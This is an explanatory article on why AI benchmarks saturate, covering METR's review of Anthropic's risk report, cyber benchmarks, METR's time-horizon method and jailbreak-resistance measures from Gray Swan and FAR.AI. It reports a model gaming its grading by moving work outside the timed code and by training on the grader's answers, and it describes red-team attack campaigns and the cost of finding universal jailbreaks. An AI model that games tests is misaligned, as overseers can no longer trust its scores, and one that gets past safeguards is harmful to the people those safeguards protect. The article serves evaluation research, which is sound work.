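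The most serious problem was that the lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. A respondent who saw a 40% chance would have given the same answer as one who saw no chance, so even a unanimous "unlikely" couldn't show that the risk was very low.

METR also objected to how Anthropic presented and followed up the survey. Anthropic told staff at the start that their answers would help decide whether the model met the threshold, and in one table it asked about capabilities that "we don't expect to see". It then questioned only the people whose answers implied a higher risk, which could have made them feel pressured to change their minds. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but it had only summaries of those conversations. One of the five had never directly given the reassuring answer, and METR expected Anthropic to correct the report to make this clear.

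METR was even more doubtful about asking staff to predict what a model could do with better tools. Its trials with software developers had made it sceptical that people accurately judge how AI affects their work. It also argued that the survey used the wrong threshold for danger, because progress could speed up enormously without full automation if AI ran every experiment while humans still chose the direction of the research.

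METR agreed with Anthropic because of its own tests of Claude models, including estimates of how long a task they can complete, and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in the original Risk Report. METR (2026) published two versions of its review, one of the original report and one that took planned corrections into account. Anthropic could have blocked publication but made no redactions.

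The survey also did little to separate models. Of the 18 people Anthropic surveyed about Mythos Preview, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so within three months. If these were five different people, they made up 28% of respondents, compared with 31% in the first answers about Opus 4.6, even though Anthropic considered Mythos Preview significantly more capable. With samples this small, a change in the share would have had to be about 31 percentage points to be statistically significant.

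### Replacing the tests

Anthropic released Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026, after adopting a new version of its safety policy. The new policy puts less weight on whether a model crosses a fixed threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk. Anthropic therefore put less emphasis in the model's system card on ruling capabilities in or out.

It left out biology tests that Opus 4.5 had saturated. It also dropped a set of creative-biology questions and the six computational tasks that Opus 4.6 had just passed, citing concerns about how some tasks were specified and scored. A new test compared models with 57 specialists at predicting and designing the function of biological sequences. Mythos Preview beat the 75th percentile of the specialists on both prediction and design but didn't match the best of them on either. Opus 4.5 did notably worse, so the test still separated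 generations of models.

For research skills, Anthropic stopped reporting most tasks with a maximum score and kept those that measure speed-ups, which have no upper limit. On the language-model training task, the average speed-up was 17 times for Opus 4.5, 34 times for Opus 4.6 and 52 times for Mythos Preview. These scores differ clearly, but all three are far above the target of 4 times, so the task can't rule out dangerous capabilities in any of the models.

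Open-ended scores also leave more room for cheating. In this task, Mythos Preview sometimes moved the work outside the part that the software timed. In a forecasting task, it found the answers that the grading software used and trained its forecasting model on them. Anthropic removed such runs and had people check the best scores.

The cyber tests changed most. Mythos Preview passed every attempt at the 35 Cybench challenges Anthropic ran. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which came out in June, doesn't list Cybench among its cyber tests. Those tests include ExploitBench, CyberGym, OSS-Fuzz and one that uses flaws in Firefox version 147. The table includes two more tests, ExploitGym and CyScenarioBench, that developers and researchers use for the same purpose.

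| Test | What earns credit | Separation between models |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Retrieving a hidden piece of text | None left at the top, with Mythos Preview at 100% |
| CyberGym | Reproducing a known flaw | Mythos Preview 83%, Opus 4.6 67%, Sonnet 4.6 65% |
| Firefox 147 | Partial or full control, starting from known flaws | Mythos Preview far ahead of Opus 4.6 |
| ExploitBench | Each of 16 levels of control reached, on 41 known flaws | Mythos 5.1 substantially ahead of Opus 5 |
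| ExploitGym | Full control only, on 898 known flaws | Mythos 5.1 substantially ahead of Opus 5 |
| CyScenarioBench | Completing a whole simulated operation | Mythos 5 36.7%, Mythos Preview 29.2%, Opus 4.8 16.6% |

CyScenarioBench counts only complete runs. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark both scored 0% on it, so their scores don't show which is better. A test that gives partial credit, such as ExploitBench, could separate two models that never reach its top level.

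A test can include many attempts but few distinct items. The Firefox test has 250 attempts, but nearly all of Mythos Preview's successes relied on the same two flaws. When Anthropic ran a second version without those flaws, Mythos Preview kept its lead and Sonnet 4.6 did better than before, perhaps because it had been wasting attempts on flaws it could recognise but not exploit.

The new tests show larger gaps between Anthropic's strongest models and its other models than among the strongest models themselves. On tests of skills such as turning known flaws into working attacks, Mythos 5 was far ahead of Opus 4.8 but only modestly ahead of Mythos Preview. Anthropic later reported that Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across its internal cyber tests and substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests in its system card.

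Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, but its safeguards pass cyber requests to Opus 4.8, so its cyber scores are close to Opus 4.8's. These lower scores measure what ordinary users can get from Fable 5, so they can't serve as a rule-out test, which is meant to show that the underlying model lacks the skills.

### How Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came to look equal

Saturated tests also made models from different developers harder to compare. After OpenAI released GPT-5.5, some commentators concluded that it was as good at cyber tasks as Mythos Preview. In *How good is Mythos?*, the blogger pointestimate wrote that the two were clearly tied on every evaluation, including the broader challenges the UK AI Security Institute had run.

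Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gives two reasons why Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had similar test results. Some of the results came from an early version of Mythos Preview that really was close to GPT-5.5, and Anthropic's partners received a much stronger version in April. Many of the tests that people first used to compare this stronger version with GPT-5.5 were nearly saturated.

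Epoch AI combined about 15 cyber benchmarks into one index to compare models more clearly. The method applies item response theory to whole benchmarks instead of single items, and assigns each benchmark a difficulty. Models don't all have to take the same benchmarks, as long as enough results overlap to link them.

Suppose two models have abilities of 4 and 5, and two benchmarks, each with a discrimination of 1.5, have difficulties of 0 and 4. The models score 99.8% and 99.9% on the easier benchmark, and 50% and 82% on the harder one. Averaging the scores would shrink the gap to 16 points, but the index can give the easier benchmark almost no weight and the harder one most of it.

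This requires knowing each benchmark's real maximum. Epoch AI found that about 5% of the flaw descriptions in CyberGym were too vague, so it set the maximum at 95%, though it suspects the true figure is lower and that CyberGym is essentially saturated. It set the maximum for ExploitGym at 65%, because the benchmark's creators estimated that 60–70% of the flaws could lead to full control. A model that succeeds on 292 of the 898 flaws therefore scores 50% instead of 33%. The results barely changed with any maximum of 50% or higher.

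On this index, the April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from large jumps on four tests, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym. The 90% intervals are wide, at 3 to 13 months for Mythos Preview and 1 to 5 months for GPT-5.5, but the index is still better evidence than tied scores on tests too easy for either model to fail.

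Epoch AI's conclusion covers only exploiting known flaws. Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding new flaws in source code, so it looked at events outside the laboratory. At 21 organisations, reports of serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free usage to its partners, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked software library.

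Anthropic's version of the general index covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, but it has the same weakness. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so the model's position on the index was uncertain. Anthropic estimated that the rate of progress had risen by a factor of 1.9 to 4.3, depending on where it split the trend.

### OpenAI's repeated attempts

OpenAI's system cards, as Epoch AI describes them, raise a similar problem. OpenAI makes 16 attempts at each hacking-competition task and estimates how often a model would succeed at least once in 12 attempts. It allows 16 attempts for its 15 simulated networks.

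Giving a model 12 attempts at each task is a sensible way to rule a skill out, since failing all 12 is stronger evidence of inability than failing once. But it works poorly for ranking strong models. If one model has a 20% chance of passing each task on a single attempt and another has a 50% chance, their chances of passing at least once in 12 attempts are 93% and nearly 100%, so a gap of 30 points shrinks to 7. Publishing both the single-attempt and the 12-attempt scores would help readers rank models as well as rule out skills.

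OpenAI also rebuilt the setup for its competition tasks. The o3 model and its predecessors ran on the original setup, while GPT-5 and later models ran on the new one, so Epoch AI keeps their results separate. Such a change can improve a test, but readers can no longer tell from the scores alone how much of any rise between o3 and GPT-5 came from the model.

### Judging risk without rule-out tests

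Anthropic has a reasonable case for relying less on rule-out tests. Models do best on well-defined tasks that are easy to check, which are also the tasks that make good automated tests. Anthropic's staff use new models every day on real projects, which reveals weaknesses that a fixed test would miss. In one example in the Mythos Preview card, the model reported that a training run had finished because it had mistaken the target for the progress so far.

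Comparison with earlier models provides another kind of evidence. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 were less capable than Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had already judged to be below the threshold for automated research. If that judgement was right, the two weaker models are below the threshold too.

A developer can plan for being wrong about a model's capabilities. Anthropic can't be sure that Mythos 5 could help people with basic training make known biological or chemical weapons, but it applies the safeguards meant for a model that could. It also wrote a report on how Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work and what would prevent this, so that its safety case wouldn't depend on a disputed judgement about the model's capabilities. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of the report.

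Each of these arguments has a weakness. Daily use gives Anthropic much more information than a test of 45 tasks, but outsiders can't check that information, and the company admits that the basis for its judgement is hard to explain. A few examples of mistakes don't show how often a model makes them, and even a model that could replace most researchers would sometimes misread a progress report.

Comparing a new model with earlier ones doesn't help when the new model is the most capable yet, as Mythos 5 was. It can also hide a dangerous change that happens in small steps, a risk Anthropic raised about one of its own biology tests. METR's reassurance about Opus 4.6 was based partly on months of public use, evidence a developer doesn't have when deciding whether to release a model.

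Once a model has safeguards, the question becomes whether they will hold. Anthropic believes that a determined and well-resourced state might have a significant chance of getting access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the model. Anthropic also judges that Mythos 5 can't replace the world's leading experts on new weapons, but says this is much less clear than it was for earlier models. In one exercise, two of three teams of general biologists using the model beat all three teams that included specialists. With only six teams, that would happen 20% of the time if the two kinds of team were equally good, and it could also happen if specialists still had an advantage.

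A wider assessment can also leave out important risks. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi finds it odd that the August 2026 edition of Anthropic's report excludes cyber risks from its main threats. He also argues that Anthropic concedes several objections in the report without changing its conclusions. Anthropic did raise its estimate of the risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low" that month, after incidents during cyber evaluations made it less certain.

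METR's recommendations would make expert judgement easier to check. They include larger surveys with neutral wording, an answer option for chances below 1%, and a record of how long each respondent had used the model. METR also suggests tracking spending on AI research and how efficiently developers turn computing power into better models. These last two measures have no maximum score, but someone would still have to decide in advance what level should cause concern.

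## METR's time-horizon tasks

METR already measures AI progress by time horizon, which in principle has no maximum. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR used such estimates in its review of Anthropic's risk report. The chart of time horizons has also spread well beyond specialists, and Nguyen and Fithian (2026) write in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that it helped prompt calls to slow AI development.

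A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a human, not how long a model can work. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

### Timing people and fitting a curve

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures a task's length. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the models. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which gives slow outliers less weight than an ordinary average does. For times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. Because the professionals have never seen the project before, their times are closer to those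 of a new hire than of someone who knows the code.

METR then runs each model six times on every task, and software marks each run as a pass or a fail. Staff check suspicious runs for reward hacking, which means getting a pass without doing what the task intended. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results. For a model with a time horizon of h, the chance of passing a task of length t is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

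where ln is the natural logarithm and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t = h, the chance is 50%. The 80% horizon is the point where the same curve crosses 80%.

Many of the tasks are similar, so METR weights each one by 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family. A family of four tasks therefore counts as much as two unrelated tasks.

### Human time in place of difficulty

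This formula has the same form as the 2PL. The logarithm of the horizon replaces ability, the logarithm of the time humans take replaces difficulty, and the slope β replaces discrimination, except that β has a separate value for each model instead of each item.

Measuring task difficulty by how long humans take gives the scale a familiar unit. Most people have some idea of what a two-hour programming task involves, but an ability of 1.19 means nothing outside the study that estimated it. Human times also let METR fit each model separately, so an estimate doesn't depend on which other models took the test. Even a task that every model fails has a human completion time, whereas ordinary IRT can't determine from the results how hard such a task is.

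The time-horizon method assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI in a regular way. This is only roughly true among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, so it should have had close to an even chance on any task that takes people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. But METR found that it passed about a third of these tasks every time and failed another third every time, so something other than length decided most of those results.

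Nguyen and Fithian used METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 models to test how well the time a task takes humans tracks its difficulty for models, which they estimated from the models' results. Difficulty rose with human time over the whole suite, but it hardly changed between about 2 and 30 minutes. A rise in horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes much less improvement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold and look the same on METR's chart. A statistical model that allowed for this flat stretch predicted held-out results better on all 12 measures they tried.

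After rescaling, the ability estimates from the item response theory (IRT) model almost matched METR's published time horizons. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of models' ability even where the task lengths it gives in hours and minutes are wrong.

The assumption is less reliable outside software. METR estimates that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer visually. It also notes that on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success, even though price should roughly indicate how long a job takes.

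### An example with five lengths

Suppose a suite has 20 tasks at each of five lengths, and two models try each task once. The success rates are invented.

| | 4 minutes | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 4 hours | 16 hours | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100% | 90% | 70% | 30% | 10% | 2 hours | 1¼ to 3½ hours |
| Model B | 100% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 90% | About 13,000 hours | 65 hours to no limit |

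Model A passes 70% of the one-hour tasks and 30% of the four-hour tasks, so its curve must cross 50% between one and four hours. There are tasks on both sides of the crossing point, and changing one or two results moves it only slightly.

Model B's success rate never falls close to 50% on the tasks, so the software extends a shallow curve far beyond the longest one. The curve reaches 50% at about 13,000 hours, or more than six years of full-time work. If Model B had failed one more of the 16-hour tasks, the estimate would have been about 1,100 hours.

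The interval has no upper limit because a flat line at 95% success fits Model B's results nearly as well as the curve does, and a flat line never falls to 50%. Similarly, a model with a perfect score gets an infinite ability estimate. The lower limit of 65 hours also depends on an assumption, that success keeps falling along the same curve past 16 hours, and the suite has no tasks long enough to test it. The suite needs tasks that Model B fails about half the time.

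### How the suite ran out

METR introduced the method in March 2025. Kwa and colleagues (2025) combined two existing task sets, HCAST and RE-Bench, with 66 new short tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models at the time, had a horizon of around 50 minutes. The best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The suite had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more, but that was enough for models that failed most one-day tasks.

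By the end of the year, METR's time-horizon estimates for the strongest models had become imprecise. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an upper limit of more than 20 hours. In January, METR (2026) released a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks and removed 15, which brought the total from 170 to 228, and it raised the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours to 31. People had completed only 5 of those 31 under timed conditions, and METR estimated the lengths of the rest.

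The larger 1.1 suite lowered the upper limit for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times, but it helped for only a few weeks. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, already describes the suite as nearly saturated.

| Model | 50% horizon on the 1.1 suite | 95% interval | Upper limit divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
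| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours | 1.8 |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 5.5 |

The first four rows are METR's January estimates. The last row is from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), which a METR employee wrote after the correction described below. The lower limit for Opus 4.6 is a little under half the estimate, which is normal for the suite. Only the upper limit is poorly constrained, as it was for Model B.

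In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. According to Nguyen and Fithian, Mythos was the last model on that version of the chart.

### What moves an estimate near the top

On March 3, 2026, METR corrected a software mistake that had made every fitted curve slightly too shallow. The mistake raised the estimated horizons of strong models, because their curves fall to 50% near or past the end of the suite, where a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. METR reports that the correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, while most older models' horizons changed less.

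The mistake itself was minor. What it revealed is how much the estimates at the top depend on choices that hardly matter further down. In the same research note, METR tried other reasonable analyses and found that most of them lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6:

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's method after the correction | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Counting every task under 15 minutes as passed | About 9 hours |
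| Allowing for errors in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Leaving out tasks that are publicly available | 7 hours 11 minutes |

In the second row, changing Opus 4.6's failures on very short tasks to passes cuts its time horizon by three hours, even though the change can only improve the model's record. The curve puts the chance of success on very short tasks close to 100%, so a few odd failures there make it shallower, and it then crosses 50% at a longer task length.

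Errors in the human times also tend to inflate models' time horizons. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times therefore probably include many whose times are too long by chance, and a model that passes those tasks gets too much credit. METR is very unsure how much correcting for this would lower the time horizons, and can't rule out any figure from 0 to 60%.

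METR ignores people's failed attempts, but when someone gives up after six hours, that is some evidence the task takes longer. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that counting those failures raises horizons by 28–47%, so not every correction lowers them. If the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by about as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, horizons would change by a factor of 2.3.

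The trend was much more robust. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% however the human times were altered, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount does not change the growth rate. Changing the tasks matters more. When METR moved to the 1.1 suite, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Some of the apparent recent speed-up could therefore come from the choice of tasks, or from wrong guesses about how long people take on the long tasks, which have rarely been timed.

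### Why there is no 99% horizon

A tool that fails half the time is useless for many jobs, so a 99% horizon would often be more relevant than a 50% one. The formula gives Model A a 99% horizon of a little over two minutes, but that is shorter than any task in the example, so the estimate is no better supported than Model B's 13,000 hours.

METR says measuring a 99% horizon properly would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, more than the whole current suite contains. This matches the rule of three for a failure rate of 1%.

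Measuring a 99% horizon would also require almost perfect tasks. If 2% of the tasks at every length were broken, even a flawless model would pass only 98% of them, so every model's 99% horizon would be zero. Broken items created the same kind of false ceiling on SWE-bench Verified, but far fewer would be enough to make the 99% horizon useless for comparing models. A few broken tasks have little effect on the 50% horizon, because a model's success rate has to fall much further to reach 50%, and by then the model is also failing many tasks that work.

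### Wide intervals and a handful of tasks

Critics have complained for some time that METR's chart rests on too few long tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, written when METR first published an estimate for Opus 4.5, argues that a model can greatly raise its estimated time horizon by getting a few of the longest tasks right, through luck or overfitting. METR's Joel Becker has more or less agreed that the estimates are sensitive to individual tasks. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes him as saying that adding or removing one task could change the 14.5-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 (apparently the figure before the correction) to something like 8 or 20 hours.

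Leaving out the suite's public tasks cuts the time horizon of Opus 4.6 by 40%, and METR traced nearly all of the drop to five tasks from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. On one of them, the success rate rose from 0% with Opus 4.5 to 100% with Opus 4.6, and on another it rose from 25% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. The RE-Bench tasks focus on optimisation, and Opus 4.6 also did particularly well on that kind of task in Anthropic's own tests. The gain is therefore probably real, but it is limited to one kind of work, and it accounts for several hours of a horizon that people read as a measure of general software skill.

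METR accepts that the intervals are wide and says readers should take them seriously. In a note on the method's limitations, one of the original paper's main authors writes that he has no idea whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5 is 3.5 hours or 6.5. He adds that comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the intervals suggest, because models tend to do well or badly on the same tasks, so an unlucky choice of tasks would shift their horizons together. He also argues that the long-run trend is the result that matters, since horizons have grown by several orders of magnitude and a twofold error barely changes the trend.

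That defence works for the trend from 2019 to 2025. It works less well for whether progress sped up in early 2026, because the answer depends on two or three models at the top of the suite, where the estimates are worst. The result for Opus 4.6 still changed Cotra's mind. In January she had predicted a best horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026, and an estimate of 12 hours by February convinced her that her forecast was much too low, even though she didn't take the exact number literally.

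### Building longer tasks

Adding longer tasks is the obvious remedy, but timing people on them is expensive. Lee reports that METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task (four working weeks) costs at least $8,000. METR typically collects about four attempts per task, which brings the cost to $32,000. Timing twenty such tasks, the number at each length in the example above, would cost $640,000, not counting failed attempts or the cost of writing the tasks. Few experienced programmers can take a month off to attempt one. Experts' guesses of how long the tasks take are much cheaper but less reliable, and reliable times matter most on the long tasks needed to measure the strongest models.

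Long tasks also stop resembling the work they represent. All of METR's tasks are self-contained and have outcomes software can check. A project that takes a person several months usually involves colleagues, changing goals and feedback from a manager. METR had no tasks in which the model works with a person, so it can't say whether a three-year horizon would mean a model could do a three-year job alone or with the usual supervision.

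On November 20, 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the new chart includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker where the work calls for judgement. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful.

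If the staff record only whether an evaluation is useful, every model scores zero on that task. Partial credit could separate the models, as it can on ExploitBench, but graders would have to agree on how to rank evaluations that aren't useful.

The link between time and difficulty also needs to be checked again for the longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the relationship, which is roughly linear over the old range, may not stay linear beyond it. If difficulty levels off again, say between 50 and 500 hours, a small improvement could make a model's time horizon ten times longer, as it once did for models with horizons of a few minutes. Testing this requires results from models that pass some of the long tasks and fail others.

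## Safety tests built to keep separating models

METR can make its suite harder by adding tasks that take people longer. Safety testers have no such simple measure of difficulty, because a one-line request can be harder for a model to handle well than a page-long one. They have tried rewriting prompts, repeating attacks, estimating the cost of an attack, and training a language model to write questions of a chosen difficulty.

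### Anthropic's rewritten prompts

Anthropic's standard test of its safeguards had about 6,000 handwritten prompts, some asking for harmful help and others making harmless requests on sensitive topics. By February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 came out, the newest Claude models handled nearly all the prompts correctly. Anthropic called the test saturated but kept it, because a clear drop in the score would still show that something had gone wrong in training.

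Anthropic also tried a harder version. It generated 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless prompts for each of 14 policy areas, 140,000 in all, and experimented with rewriting them in different styles. The rewriting made the purpose of the harmful requests less obvious and gave the harmless ones elaborate justifications or an academic setting. For example, a plain question about unconscious bias became a question from a graduate student who needed the answer for a thesis chapter.

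The new prompts are all in English, so the table compares them with the English part of the old test.

| | Harmful responses to harmful requests, old test | New test | Refusals of harmless requests, old test | New test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.89% | 0.82% | 0.37% | 0.04% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.52% | 0.72% | 0.22% | 0.83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.40% | 1.60% | 0.04% | 8.50% |
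| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.00% | 1.38% | 0.04% | 6.01% |

Anthropic's own comparison uses the old test's average over seven languages. On that basis, Opus 4.6 went from 99.64% harmless responses on the old harmful requests to 99.18% on the new ones, which makes the new version look slightly harder. In English alone, it did slightly better on the new prompts. (The match isn't exact, because the old test also covers explosives and the new one doesn't.)

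On the new harmful requests, Opus 4.5 beat Opus 4.6 by 0.1 percentage points. The difference was statistically significant because there were 70,000 harmful prompts, not because the prompts were difficult. With 6,000 prompts, the same gap would be only about 0.6 standard errors. When Anthropic examined the responses, it found no meaningful difference in safety between the two models.

Rewriting the harmless requests had a much larger effect. Sonnet 4.5 refused 8.5% of the new prompts, and Opus 4.6 refused 0.04%. But Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, which refused the most on the new test, had refused the fewest on the old one. If the new prompts were just harder versions of the old ones, the order of the models should have stayed roughly the same.

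The new prompts seem to measure how a model reacts to a long justification instead. In one example, a medical student describes a hospital placement at length before asking about common symptoms of chemical exposure. Sonnet 4.5 took the detail as a possible sign of a made-up story and declined, while Opus 4.6 answered.

Opus 4.6 was already at the ceiling of the new harmless set when Anthropic published the results. Anthropic also reports very low over-refusal for the later models Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and in July 2026 it put Opus 5's over-refusal rates among the lowest of any recent model. The Opus 5 system card has no separate section for higher-difficulty prompts.

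Tests using single harmful requests or longer conversations can still find some differences between models. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. In a new set of multi-turn tests about elections, Anthropic found fewer failed and borderline responses from Opus 5 than from Opus 4.8.

### Repeated attempts

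Two models that nearly always respond safely can still differ in how long they resist repeated attacks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publicly reports safety results for 78 models. The company keeps its benchmark items private to keep them out of training data, although privacy alone doesn't prevent saturation. It collects attacks through public competitions, which have paid more than $1 million in prizes.

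Gray Swan reports the chance that a single attack attempt gets past a model's safeguards against chemical misuse. In November 2026, the chance was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. As pass rates, these would be 98.6% and 94.3%, both near the top of the range.

If a model has a chance p of failing on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of failing at least once in k attempts is

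1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Attempts | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 4 Neon | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% | 5.7% | 4 |
| 10 | 13% | 44% | 31 |
| 32 | 36% | 85% | 48 |
| 50 | 51% | 95% | 44 |
| 100 | 76% | 99.7% | 24 |
| 200 | 94% | Nearly 100% | 6 |

The gap is widest at 32 attempts, where Astra would usually withstand them and Neon would usually fail. By 200 attempts, the scores are close together again.

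The improvement comes from running more attempts, since the formula only restates the two failure rates. Suppose a tester tries 100 prompts once each. Astra would fail 1.4 times on average and Neon 5.7 times, a gap of about 1.7 standard errors. With ten independent attempts at each prompt, the averages would be 14 and 57 failures, and the gap would be 5.2 standard errors.

Counting every failure is the better way to rank models because it takes fewer attempts. The expected gap between Astra and Neon would reach statistical significance after about 140 attempts per model, compared with about 190 if the tester ran sets of 32 attempts and recorded only whether each set contained a failure. The chance of at least one failure in a set is more useful for estimating what a persistent attacker could get.

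Real attempts aren't independent, partly because some prompts are much more likely to work than others. Here are three ways in which a model could fail 1.4% of attempts on average:

| How the failures are spread | Chance of at least one failure in 50 tries at a random prompt |
|---|---|
| Every prompt works 1.4% of the time | 51% |
| One prompt in ten works 14% of the time, and the rest never work | 10% |
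| 1.4% of prompts always work, and the rest never work | 1.4% |

Repeated tries could even reverse a ranking. If one model always failed on 5.7% of prompts and never on the rest, at least one of 50 tries at a random prompt would still succeed only 5.7% of the time. For a model that failed 1.4% of the time on every prompt, that figure would be 51%.

Attackers also learn, and can change their approach after failing or reuse what worked. In Gray Swan's November 2026 competition, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and got past the safeguards 157,308 times, or 2.8% of the time. Only 1,179 of them succeeded, averaging 133 successes each.

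If every message had an independent 2.8% chance of success, someone who sent 100 messages would succeed at least once 94% of the time. People sent more than 1,200 messages on average, yet 74% of them never succeeded. Skill probably explains some of this, but these totals don't prove it, because many people may have given up after a few tries. Gray Swan also counts each message as an attempt, and messages in the same conversation build on each other, so the attempts aren't independent.

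The figures of 51% and 95% therefore illustrate how repetition spreads scores out, but they don't predict what 50 real attempts would achieve. To find that out, a tester has to run the 50 attempts with the kind of attacker they are concerned about.

### The cost of defeating a safeguard

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, scores models by the cost of attacking them instead of by pass rate. In July 2026, it tested the safeguards of four leading models in five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological or nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much an attacker would spend to find a "universal" attack, meaning one that works on more than 75% of the harmful requests in a domain.

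| Model | Universal attacks among 1,000 chosen at random | Among 500 guided by experts | Average cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The average cost is the total spent on random attacks divided by the number of universal ones found. An attack counts towards a model's total if it is universal in at least one domain.

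Like human time on METR's scale, cost has no maximum. It also separates the safest models, because halving the share of attacks that work doubles the cost, whether the share falls from 6% to 3% or from 0.2% to 0.1%. On a percentage scale, the second drop would hardly be visible.

When no attack on a model succeeds, the calculation would divide by zero, so Timm and colleagues report a lower bound. They are 95% confident that finding a universal attack on such a model, if one exists, would cost at least $14,200. The reasoning resembles the rule of three. If none of 1,000 randomly chosen attacks works, the share that would work is probably below 0.3%, and an attacker should expect to try more than 300 before finding one.

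This bound depends partly on how many attacks the testers tried, so 2,000 attacks without a success would roughly double it even if the model hadn't changed. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are both at the bound in every domain, so the leaderboard couldn't rank them even at launch. Their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, had no universal failures either. An attack that works on 70% of requests doesn't count as universal, so the average success rates that Timm and colleagues also report might show differences that the prices don't.

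All four models are at the bound in biology, including the two that failed often elsewhere. The automated grader may be part of the reason. When experts checked it against human labels, it missed 20 of the 60 biology responses that people judged harmful. If it missed a third of successes at random, an attack that worked on every biology request would score about 67%, below the 75% threshold. The misses probably aren't random, because ten expert-guided attacks reached the threshold in biology against the older Grok 4.3. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that the grader misses successes but don't think this affects the comparison between models.

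The prices also depend on how researchers calculate them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, again divides total spending by the number of universal attacks. This gives a cost of $24 for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain, the model's weakest by this measure. Timm and colleagues also give a more careful estimate of $206, which accounts for near-duplicate attacks and the cost of confirming that an attack is reliable. By that estimate, cyber is Grok 4.5's strongest domain apart from biology. The estimate is $954 for an attacker who runs the full test on every candidate.

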